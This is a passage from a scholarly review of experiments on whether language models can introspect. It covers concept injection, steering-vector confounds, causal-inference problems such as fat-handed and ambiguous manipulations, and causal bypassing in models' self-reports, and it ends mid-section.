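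| | Llama 3 70B, correct answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, correct answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from 30 examples | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Probe on correct and false answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up simple properties such as how common a name is, which affects both how well a model recalls a fact and how readily it accepts a contradiction. The comparison is less evenly matched than in the retest of Ji-An and colleagues' task, because the probes were trained on about 450 examples while the models saw 30. The probes' results show that the names carry enough information to predict the levels this well, but not that a model could learn to do so from 30 examples.

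Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also intervened on the model by injecting a vector for the false answer. The model then predicted a higher level for that answer and a lower one for the correct answer, which they took as evidence that it was monitoring its beliefs. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may have been estimating the levels from the names, and that the injection disturbed this estimate. If so, the injection changed the report even though the report did not depend on Belief Dominance.

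#### Keeping the text fixed

An experimenter can keep the text the same to rule out the possibility that the model reads the answer off it. In Ji-An and colleagues' task, the experimenter would take one sentence and move its activation along the probe's direction until it crossed the cutoff. A probe on the input embeddings would then do no better than chance, because the words would be identical on both sides of the cutoff. Concept injection already keeps the text the same, as in the paired runs of Zou and colleagues. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection requires privileged access by design.

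Even if the label followed the activation, that would not show that the model was reporting on itself. Moving the activation along the morality direction might change how the model judges the sentence, and the model could then choose the label based on that judgement. Singh and colleagues compare this to sentiment analysis, which is not usually regarded as introspection even though the model also derives its answer from its own activations.

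## Manipulations that change several things at once

If an experimenter changes a model's activations and keeps the text fixed, any change in the model's report must come from the change to the activations. But it may come from an unintended part of that change. For example, a vector that moves a sentence's probe score across the cutoff could also make the model more confident, or more inclined to answer "1" regardless of the sentence.

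Fat-handed manipulations change other causes of the outcome as well as their target. For example, researchers can reduce obesity through exercise or diet, and the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that the two methods would lower mortality by different amounts because each also affects health in other ways. They concluded that policymakers may do better to study diet and exercise than obesity. Dong replies in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that obesity may have a definite effect on mortality even if neither an exercise trial nor a diet trial measures it correctly. If researchers know how much exercise lowers mortality without weight loss, they can subtract that amount from the total reduction in the exercise trial.

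Researchers can also remove a side effect if they can measure the variable it goes through. Suppose exercise lowers mortality partly by building muscle. Comparing people with equal muscle strength would remove that effect from the result. But Scheines says in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* that the problem is fatal to causal inference if the intervention affects the outcome directly, with nothing in between to measure.

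### Total cholesterol

Sometimes the problem is the target variable rather than the manipulation. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers who don't know this measure only total cholesterol. In the example's population, 20 percent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 percent have high LDL.

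| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

The average risk in this population is about 48 percent. A treatment that gives everyone medium total cholesterol could lower the risk to 10 percent or raise it to 80 percent, depending on which kind of cholesterol is high. In observational data, people with a medium total have a risk of about 61 percent, because most of them have high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They point out that a randomized trial of one treatment would produce a single figure, without showing that it depended on how the treatment worked.

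An ambiguous manipulation can still have a definite effect on some outcomes. In another version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol give a 30 percent risk of heart disease, so the treatment's effect on that risk is the same whichever one it uses. Its effect on a different disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous.

Better control of side effects would not solve the cholesterol problem. Dong observes that when a variable lumps together several causes, changing the total while holding one part fixed just changes the other part. The researchers should replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL.

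"The concept of bread is active" may be an ambiguous variable, like total cholesterol. One researcher could make a bread vector from requests to talk about bread, and another could make one from recipes. Both vectors might raise a bread probe's score by the same amount, but the first might prepare the model to explain something and the second to list ingredients. If the two vectors lead to different self-reports, the probe's score is not enough to identify the state that matters. If several vectors made in different ways lead to the same self-reports, the ambiguity is probably harmless for studying those reports.

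### Eronen's argument about psychology

*Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) argues that interventions on psychological states are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, and that researchers have no established way to draw causal conclusions from them. Psychologists can't change a thought or feeling directly, so they have to use instructions, pictures or tasks, which usually affect several states at once. For example, *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) argues that researchers probably can't yet make people feel a loss of control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety.

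Eronen and Bringmann apply the argument to ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, participants resist a plate of cookies and then work on a difficult puzzle. If they do worse than a comparison group, the theory attributes this to their having used up some of their self-control. But resisting the cookies may also have made them angry or less motivated, so even a large effect would not show that self-control was the cause. When many laboratories repeated the experiment with a different task, the average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations.

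The argument applies to experiments in which the supposed cause is itself a mental state, not to psychological experiments in general. An experimenter can cleanly test whether resisting cookies affects performance on puzzles, because the cookies are outside the participant's mind.

It is also hard to find out afterwards what an intervention changed. Psychologists measure motivation and anger through questionnaires and behaviour, so they cannot directly check whether a task affected only self-control. One label can also cover several different states. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) discusses "impaired concentration", which patients may use for a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. If these have different causes and effects, a single score for impaired concentration does not measure any one of them.

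### What readable activations solve

A researcher who steers a language model is in a much better position to check what changed, because they can record every activation with and without the steering vector and subtract one record from the other.

But the result is a long list of changed numbers, because an injection at one layer can alter activations at every later layer. The researcher wants to know whether the model became more confident or more agreeable. To find a change in confidence, the researcher needs a way to measure it, such as a probe. By Eronen's standard, the probe is a valid measure only if the model's confidence causes the probe's score. "Confidence" might also cover several states, as "impaired concentration" does. Full access to the activations therefore removes most of the measurement error, but the researcher still has to interpret the changes.

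Researchers with access to a model's activations can run a kind of test that psychologists can't. If they suspect a side effect, they can restore the relevant activations to their values from the unsteered run and see whether the report changes back. This can show whether a particular group of activations carries the effect, even if no one yet knows what those activations represent. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they copied attention-head outputs between runs.

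### Thoughts and the activations that make them up

No experiment can remove the overlap between a language model's thoughts, if it has any, and its activations. The thoughts would consist of patterns in the activations, so a thought of bread couldn't begin or end while every activation stayed the same. Philosophers say that such a thought supervenes on the activations.

Baumgartner argues that this dependence is a problem for Woodward's theory. Let T be the thought of bread and A the activations that make it up.

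1. Any manipulation that changes T must also change A.
2. A affects the model's report, because later layers compute the report from A.
3. T does not cause A, since the thought consists of those activations.
4. The manipulation therefore affects the report by a path through A that does not go through T, which violates the third of Woodward's 2003 conditions.
5. The experimenter can't block this path by holding A fixed, because T would then be fixed too.

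It would follow that nobody can intervene on a thought, and therefore that thoughts don't cause reports. The argument applies equally outside language models, to human beliefs and brain states or to total cholesterol and its two components.

A similar difficulty arises for parts and wholes. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism behind a phenomenon if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes Baumgartner and Casini's objection that such ideal interventions are impossible because nobody can manipulate a whole independently of its parts.

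Woodward amended the conditions in 2015 to address this problem. According to Dong, the change applies when a causal model includes both X and a lower-level variable that X depends on in a way that is not merely causal. A path from the intervention to Y through that lower-level variable no longer counts against the intervention. An injection that changes a thought by changing the activations that make it up can therefore be clean.

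In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that once Woodward's theory is amended to allow for such dependence, Craver's experiments can no longer provide evidence about which parts make up a phenomenon. They propose using the overlap itself as indirect evidence. If every way of changing the phenomenon also changes certain parts, the phenomenon may consist of those parts. In this literature, "fat-handed" refers to an unavoidable overlap. Eronen and Bringmann note that the fat-handedness they criticize in psychology is a separate matter.

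For a bread vector, the amendment allows changes to the activations that make up the thought of bread, but not every other change the vector makes. One test is whether the model could have the thought without the change. If it can think about bread while unsure of itself, a rise in confidence is a side effect. A readiness to say "bread" is harder to classify. It might be a separate state, or it might be part of what thinking about bread amounts to in a system that produces text. If it is part of the thought, a researcher who removed it from the vector would no longer be injecting the whole thought.

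The amendment also does not make ambiguous manipulations safe. Total cholesterol depends on HDL and LDL by definition, so the amended conditions permit a manipulation that changes all three. The resulting risk of heart disease could still be either 10 or 80 percent.

### What a concept vector might contain

Lindsey's method subtracts an average, so the bread vector keeps anything unusual about the "bread" request, including properties unrelated to bread. For example, "bread" may be a more common word than most in the baseline, or lead to a reply in a different format. The model may also be more confident about bread than about "secrecy".

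I invented the numbers below, assuming that the four components are orthogonal. R is again the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no".

| Component | Recording for "bread" | Average for other words | Bread vector | Effect on R per unit | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of bread | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Word frequency and format | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
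| Push toward "yes" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The vector's length is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, so its cosine similarity to the pure bread direction is 4/5, or 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. Despite this high similarity, if R starts at −4 and the injection raises it to 0, the concept contributes only one of those four points. The push toward "yes" produces half the effect, though it makes up only 4 percent of the vector's squared length.

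A researcher who knew these directions could subtract the unwanted components from the vector before injecting it. In a real model, the researcher first has to find those directions, and a direction that predicts confidence may not be the one the model uses.

### What the usual controls subtract

A sham injection is a control trial without a vector. It measures how often the model claims an injection because of the prompt or a general tendency to say yes. In the example, it gives the starting value of −4. It can't detect a push toward "yes" that comes from the vector itself, so the whole four-point rise remains unexplained.

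Norm-matched vectors are random vectors of the same length as the concept vector. They test whether any disturbance of that size would produce the same report. However, a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions has only a small component along any given direction. With 5,120 dimensions, as in OLMo 3 32B, a random vector of length 5 typically has a component of 5/√5120, or about 0.07. This would change R by only about 0.14, up or down, compared with 2 for the bread vector's push toward "yes". The control therefore leaves almost all of the bread vector's push uncontrolled.

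Vectors of equal length can also disrupt a model by different amounts. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that random vectors mostly miss the directions a model uses and so disrupt it less than a concept vector of the same length. A model that responds only to disruption would then seem to recognize the concept. Ferrara's remedy is to adjust the random vector's strength until it changes the model's next-token probabilities as much as the concept vector does. This is a fairer test of whether the model is reacting to disruption, but the adjusted random vector may still not push the model toward answering "yes".

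Varying the dose shows whether stronger injections produce more reports. In the example, doubling the vector raises R to 4 and the probability of "yes" to 98 percent, while halving it gives an R of −2 and a probability of 12 percent. A vector that contained only two units of the push toward "yes" would produce exactly the same results, so varying the dose can't separate components that grow in proportion.

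These manipulations are more useful when the side effect disappears at a dose the model can still report. If a model detects injections that make no measurable difference to its output, it can't be inferring them from damage to that output. Ferrara proposes estimating the detection rate, minus the sham rate, as the change in output approaches zero. But a very weak injection may be too weak for even a genuinely introspective model to report. Even a positive result wouldn't rule out that the injection biases only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about injections, since that bias might not show up in its other output.

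Lindsey's vector remains active while the model reads the experimenter's question, so it could also change how the model understands that question. Ferrara compares runs where the manipulation continues through the question with runs where it stops beforehand. Stopping early removes this side effect, but any report must then rely on traces stored from earlier tokens.

### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

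Ferrara used these controls on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave each model questions from standard tests of subjects such as arithmetic and general knowledge, altered its activations, and then asked whether its computation had changed and how sure it was. Each altered run was paired with a sham run on the same question. Another copy of the model, with normal activations, also judged from the visible text alone whether a change had occurred.

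In two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, Ferrara varied the strength of the intervention by multiplying an activation by different numbers. A multiplier of 1 left the activation unchanged, and multipliers further from 1 altered it more. Ferrara measured how much each multiplier shifted the next-token probabilities.

Neither model's reports distinguished altered runs from sham runs to any useful degree. Across 11,216 pairs, the score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. A statistical test put the advantage over guessing below 0.0015. In a smaller set of runs covering all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B always denied a change, while Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9 percent of altered runs but also in 89.5 percent of sham runs.

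Information about the intervention was available to the models, so a lack of it does not explain the result. A probe on the altered layer correctly classified 95.8 percent of held-out runs in Qwen2.5-7B and 75 percent in Mistral-7B, and probes on later layers made no errors in 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes. In tests with random vectors it had not seen in training, this version correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs.

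The random controls matched the intended manipulation better in some models than in others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random vector changed the output almost exactly as much as the manipulation did (0.231 versus 0.234 on Ferrara's measure). For Mistral-7B, it changed the output about 40 percent more. For the other six models, Ferrara used random vectors of a standard length without matching their effect. Ferrara did not estimate how much of the detection rate came from side effects on the output. That estimate requires dividing by the detection advantage, which was only 0.0014. It also requires checking which runs used the altered activation, which Ferrara had not yet done.

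The manipulations had at least one side effect on the measurement, which was to make more replies unreadable. In a further set of runs on three models, 14.4 percent of replies were unreadable after a manipulation, compared with 11.1 percent after a sham. Excluding unreadable replies therefore removes a larger share of the altered runs than of the sham runs. In the dose experiment, counting unreadable replies as failures to detect anything changed the small positive result into a larger negative one.

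Qwen2.5-7B's average reported confidence in its denials was 0.62 when Ferrara had altered its activations and 0.86 when not. Ferrara takes this as a sign that some information about the change reaches the model's output without affecting its yes-or-no answer. But a manipulation that made the model less sure of everything would produce the same pattern. Asking for its confidence in unrelated answers under the same manipulation would help distinguish these two explanations.

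The yes-or-no answers could also hide a smaller effect. Ferrara ran the models at temperature 0, so the answer would still be "no" if R rose from −4 to −1. Comparing the logits, as Zou and colleagues did, would have detected the rise.

These results provide little evidence about whether a model can recognize a thought of bread. Ferrara's manipulations zeroed, scaled or replaced activations without adding a known concept, so the models had no concept to name. The eight models were also smaller than Gemma 3 27B, which detected some concept injections in Macar and colleagues' experiments.

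## Reports that bypass the state they describe

The hardest side effects to notice are those that make a model's report correct. Suppose a researcher trains a model to take risks, and the same training also teaches it to call itself a risk-taker. The description fits the behaviour, but the model would keep giving it even if something else later made the model cautious. This is causal bypassing, where the report matches the state only because one intervention produced both.

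### Two routes to a correct report

The argument for worrying about causal bypassing has five steps.

1. A self-report is introspective only if the model gives it because it is in the state it reports. This is Lindsey's grounding requirement.
2. To test for grounding, researchers change the state and check whether the report changes to match.
3. If the report depends on the state, it will change to match.
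4. If the intervention affects the report directly, the report may also change to match, even if it does not depend on the state at all.
5. A matching report is therefore evidence of grounding only if the researchers can rule out a direct effect.

Researchers hope that the intervention changes the state and that the state then changes the report. In causal bypassing, the intervention affects the state and the report separately, and the state has no effect on the report. The intervention's direct effect on the report violates Woodward's third condition, which allows an intervention to affect the outcome only through its target.

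Repeating the experiment does not show which diagram is right, because a researcher could train 100 models to have 100 different preferences, and under either diagram each model could describe its own preferences correctly. The diagrams make different predictions only when something other than that training changes the state. For example, a child whose parents reward her for saving and call her thrifty may grow up to save money and describe herself as thrifty. If she later starts to overspend, her description will change only if it depends on her spending rather than on what her parents said. For the same reason, a grounded report is more likely to stay accurate in situations that training did not cover.

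### Training a tendency and its description

Fine-tuning, which means further training a model on chosen examples, is especially prone to this problem. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices such as a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example had described them that way. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out that the models may have had access to their new tendency, or the training may have instilled the self-description along with it. Betley and colleagues had also left both possibilities open.

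Training a model on examples can teach it a self-description that none of them contain. In ordinary text, people who gamble often call themselves gamblers, so a model learns to associate the behavior with the description. Training it to gamble more may then also make it more likely to use the word "risk" when asked about its preferences.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the risk experiment on Google's Gemma 2 9B, training only a tiny set of added weights in one layer. The model described its tendency correctly in every test response. They got the same result when they replaced the added weights with a single steering vector. The test questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a vector that merely favoured the word "risk" would pass that question. But the vector might instead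 have given the model a general preference for risk that both its choices and its self-descriptions depended on, in which case the reports would be grounded.

Steering experiments show that an intervention can change a model's self-reported appetite for risk without changing the appetite itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models answered personality questionnaires or played gambling games. They made some steering vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people and others from the model's own choices in the games. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

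Vectors made from descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed behaviour in none of the 40 corresponding combinations for the games. Vectors made from the models' choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers.

Kocielnik and colleagues then added one vector of each kind at the same time, and reported and actual risk-taking rose or fell together. One vector was mostly changing the answers and the other the behaviour, but a researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the model was reporting its tendency. Reversing one vector moved reports and behaviour in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. The experiment produced causal bypassing deliberately, which shows that what the second diagram describes can occur in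 a real model. It does not show that fine-tuning works the same way.

### Reports of random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues asked for more detailed descriptions than "risk-seeking". They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary shoppers. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. His choices depended on a weight for each attribute, which the researchers drew at random between −100 and 100 and left out of the training examples.

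After training, the weights implied by the models' choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

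Random weights prevent a model from answering by common sense, and separate conversations prevent it from inferring the weights from its earlier choices. But its reports could still bypass the weights they describe. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have disposed the models to report the weights accurately without introspecting.

In a further experiment, they trained the models on correct reports and then asked them about 100 new shoppers. The models had not been trained on these shoppers' preferences, so they had to decide for themselves what each one would want. The correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning cannot have taught the models these weights, since it never set them. But general knowledge of what people like in a breakfast cereal could explain both how a model chooses for Jean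 Valjean and what it says about the choice. The extra training might only have taught the models to express that knowledge as numbers.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the model for the difference between the two diagrams. They repeated the shopping experiment on the open model Qwen3-32B and saved copies of it during training. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore learn a tendency well before it can describe that tendency. This counts against the simplest version of the bypassing explanation, in which the same examples teach both at once, but the model could still have learned the description later by a separate route.

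They next trained small add-ons, each for one new shopper, on top of the 1,000-step and 3,000-step models. For each add-on, they estimated how much every part contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. If the reports draw on the preferences that drive the choices, the same parts should matter for both. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. For choices, layer 38 mattered most in the accurate group and layer 49 in the other.

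This is the best evidence so far that a fine-tuned model's reports can draw on the preferences they describe. It is far from conclusive, because all the accurate models came from the version trained for 3,000 steps, and the longer training might have increased the overlap for some other reason. The same weights could also produce the choice and the report by separate routes. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method cannot classify a single model with confidence. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but ungrounded.

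Another experiment supports their explanation of why accurate reports arrive late. The smaller Qwen3-14B reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference in layers early enough for the layers that produce descriptions to use it. If so, the report does depend on the stored preference.

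### Naming the injected concept

Concept injection involves no training, so it cannot teach a model to describe itself. But it can bypass the state even more directly, by pushing the model toward saying the word for the injected concept, as in Lindsey's "love" example. The model then names the concept correctly whether or not its answer depends on what it was thinking about.

Lindsey also asked models "What are you thinking about?" while injecting a concept. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the concept much more often than other models. Lindsey considers this less impressive than the main experiment, because an impulse to talk about the concept could explain it on its own. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise find it unsurprising that a model says "bread" after someone adds a bread direction in a late layer, and they concentrate on detection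 instead.

Detection looks safer than naming the injected concept because the correct answer is "yes", and a vector made from a request to talk about bread has nothing to do with tampering. Such a vector could plausibly make a model say "bread", but it is harder to see how it could make the model say that someone had injected a thought, unless the model had registered some change in its own state. On this argument, the "yes" is stronger evidence of grounding than the name that follows it.

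### Saying yes to make room for bread

The argument doesn't account for the wording of the question, in which the experimenter asks the model to name a concept only if it has said yes. If the vector inclines the model to bring up bread, saying "yes" is the natural way to get to it. A dinner guest who is eager to talk about sailing might do the same when someone asks if he had any strange dreams last night. He might say yes and invent one about a boat, and he would say so even if he had not dreamed at all. The model's "yes" would also be a pretext, but it would always be correct, because the injection that inclines the model to mention bread also makes the answer true.

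Lindsey's main safeguards do not exclude this possibility. The grader accepted only replies that claimed detection before naming the concept, which is the order we would expect if the objection were right. The unrelated yes-or-no questions test whether the vector makes the model more likely to say "yes" in general, but saying "yes" to them would not give the model a better opportunity to mention bread.

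Lindsey's "concept of your choice" prompt addresses the objection more directly, because a model biased toward mentioning bread could do so after either answer. The detection rate was 18 percent, close to the original 20 percent, but with 50 trials per prompt, the test could easily have missed a true drop of ten percentage points.

Macar and colleagues tested the same idea on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. One of their prompts copied Lindsey's, and another promised a reward for detection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. Under these prompts, both models still detected injections at moderate rates and made no false claims. Macar and colleagues conclude that the models do not claim detection merely as an excuse to discuss the concept.

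The penalty is a harder test than the free choice of topic, because it gives the model a reason not to mention bread. But a written instruction may not cancel an inclination created by the vector, which acts on the model whatever the prompt says. The most informative replies would be those that claim detection but name no concept. Macar and colleagues also report a result that fits the objection. They found a direction that separates the concepts whose injection Gemma usually detects from those it usually misses. Concepts further toward the detected end tended to be easier for the model to put into words, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. An inclination to mention the concept would produce this pattern, though several other explanations would also fit.

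An experimenter could remove the incentive by telling the model that every injection concerns the ocean, and then injecting bread. Saying yes would then lead the model to talk about the ocean, so an inclination to talk about bread would be no reason to say yes. The experiment by Zou and colleagues has a similar advantage, because the model has to say which of ten positions received the injection, and an inclination to talk about bread does not favour any one position.

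### Apples

Models' wrong guesses provide another test. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald ran Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent replies and correctly identified the concept in 1 to 14 percent. Llama's ranges were 4 to 32 percent and 1 to 13 percent. Neither model claimed an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

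Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8 percent) were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words such as "dog". Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a standard example of a word, since it gave "apple" a probability of 97 percent when asked to "Name a word" without any injection. That explanation does not work for Llama, which gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01 percent for the same request.

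These guesses are hard to reconcile with the idea that models say yes because that leads into mentioning the injected concept. If a model said yes because the vector pushed it toward talking about volcanoes, it should have gone on to talk about volcanoes. The vector might instead push the model toward naming some concept, not necessarily the injected one, but this weaker objection no longer explains the yes as a way to bring up the injected concept.

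Lederman and Mahowald also conclude that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They argue that if detection gave a model some idea of the content, its wrong guesses should at least be related to the injected concept. But the lack of related wrong guesses is partly a result of their grading. They instructed the grader to count anything in the same area of meaning as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", so near misses never appeared among the wrong guesses. Their absence is therefore unsurprising, although the number of "apple" guesses is still striking.

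Two other experiments, both on Qwen, examine how the model comes to name the injected concept correctly. In the first, the researchers steered the model while it read the prompt and stopped before it began to reply. The model detected the injection about as often as it did under continuous steering, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. At those layers, the correct name seems to come largely from steering that continues while the model writes, as the bypassing account of naming predicts.

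The result was different at earlier layers. When the researchers injected the concept anywhere from layer 20 to layer 40, stopping before the reply made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned it, so something about the concept must have survived from the prompt. This range includes layers 20 to 35, where Lederman and Mahowald consider detection most credible after controlling for a push toward "yes". The evidence that naming depends on continued steering is therefore weakest at the layers where the evidence for detection is best.

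The second experiment measured when the guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct guesses came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words when it was at layer 35. The model's claim of detection was often clear from the first token. Lederman and Mahowald suggest the model defaults to "apple" unless the steering has time to push it toward the right word. Since steering continued throughout these replies, the model may also have written other words related to the concept and guessed from those, which would violate Lindsey's internality requirement.

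### Choosing a number after the injection has ended

*Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that models can identify what was injected. During a first exchange, they injected one of nine concepts, including bread, love, death and programming, at layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They removed the vector before asking about the concept, so the injection could affect the answer only through the cache. Lederman and Mahowald, by contrast, kept steering until the end of the question.

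The researchers supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the model would continue with "yes". With a plain description of the experiment in the prompt, an injection raised this probability from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. They then added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, which also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document in the prompt, an injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent.

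They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Across 16 versions of the prompt, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while random vectors of equal length raised it by 0.24. The vector's length alone therefore can't explain the effect. But the model could still be reacting to how much a concept vector disrupts it, according to Ferrara's argument about random vectors.

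#### Bits of information

To test identification, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection", and asked for the number of the one they had injected. They shuffled the list between runs. A lingering tendency to say "bread" would not help the model answer "7", so this design rules out the shortcut in the "love" example.

They measured success by mutual information, the amount that the injected concept reveals about the model's answer and vice versa:

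$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{concept})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the answers had nothing to do with the injected concept, $I$ would be 0. If the model always chose correctly among nine equally likely concepts, $I$ would be $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits.

The result was 0.61 bits with the plain description and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection. The highest figure for any prompt was 1.66 bits, about as informative as narrowing nine candidates down to three. All three figures come from layer 62, where the researchers converted the residual stream into token probabilities as if it were the final layer. The information dropped sharply in the last two layers, so the figures measure what was available inside the model shortly before it answered and overstate what a user would learn from the answer.

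Success also varied widely by concept. With the document on introspection, the model chose "programming" in 99.7 percent of the trials that injected it, but it also chose it 43 percent of the time on average across all nine injected concepts. "Love" was a clearer success in relative terms, because the model chose it in 39 percent of the trials that injected it, eight times its average rate. The model chose "bread" in only 0.2 percent of the trials that injected it, no better than its average rate.

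#### What persistence shows

The large difference between the tasks could explain why these results seem to conflict with the "apple" answers. Choosing from nine listed options is easier than naming one of 821 concepts without a list, just as people can often recognize a name they could not recall. A model could have some information about the concept and still say "apple" when it has to produce the word.

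Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept persists in the cache, but they deny that this shows introspection. The effects of steering could last into the second exchange without the model recognizing them as anything about itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree in the current version of their paper, where they claim only "concept-specific intervention reporting", in which the injected representation persists and later processing uses it to answer. They add that none of their results requires the model to monitor its own states, and that a signal of something unusual, combined with the persisting representation, could produce both the "yes" and the correct number.

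However, an injection whose effects persist in the cache does not necessarily bypass the state being reported. If the question is which concept was active during the first exchange, then the injection changed that state, the state left traces in the cache, and the traces affected the answer. The state is therefore part of the causal path to the report, as a clean intervention requires. Only Lindsey's fourth criterion, that the model must represent the fact that it had the thought, remains unmet. The model could also have picked "bread" from the list if the first message had been about bread in plain words, and that would not count as introspection.

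The answer also may not be a report about the injection at all. To check, the researchers could show the model the same shuffled list and ask which topic it would most like to discuss. If the injection increased how often the model picked the injected concept by as much as it did with the original question, the model would be choosing whichever concept was most active, with no sign that it was answering the question about the injection.

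The "yes" answers raise a similar doubt. Detection was most accurate, at 84 percent against 50 for guessing, when the prompt asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included a passage of meaningless filler text. A model can answer that question correctly just because a concept is active, without detecting an injection. The effect of the document about introspection also varied between models. With it, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6 percent accuracy, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75.2 percent to 37.9, largely because it now claimed an injection in 97 percent of the trials without one.

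## Injections that push the model toward saying yes

Adding a vector to a model's activations may also raise the score of "yes" on any question, including "Is the Earth flat?" The model might then say "yes" to the detection question for a reason unrelated to bread or to its own states, and this would look like successful detection.

### Two ways to favour "yes"

An injection can push toward "yes" directly. As before, let R be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and let $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ be the rows of the model's final matrix that produce those two logits. Leaving aside a rescaling step, adding $\alpha v$ to the final vector changes R by

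$$\Delta R = \alpha\, v \cdot (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})$$

The question doesn't appear in this formula, so the change is the same whatever the experimenter asked. Later layers process an injection made at an earlier layer, so its effect can depend on the question, but it may still raise R on most questions.

An injection can also make the model less confident in all its answers. Suppose it shrinks every value of R to a fifth of its size. On a question where R was −4, R rises by 3.2 to −0.8, which moves the model toward "yes". On "Is the Earth round?", R falls from 4 to 0.8, which moves the model toward "no". Most models firmly deny an injection when there is none, so a loss of confidence would also lead to more claims of detection.

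Researchers measure both effects by asking control questions whose answer is obviously "no" under the same injection. They subtract the change in R on these questions from the change in R on the detection question. If the difference is close to zero, the injection had no effect specific to the detection question.

### Counting answers or comparing scores

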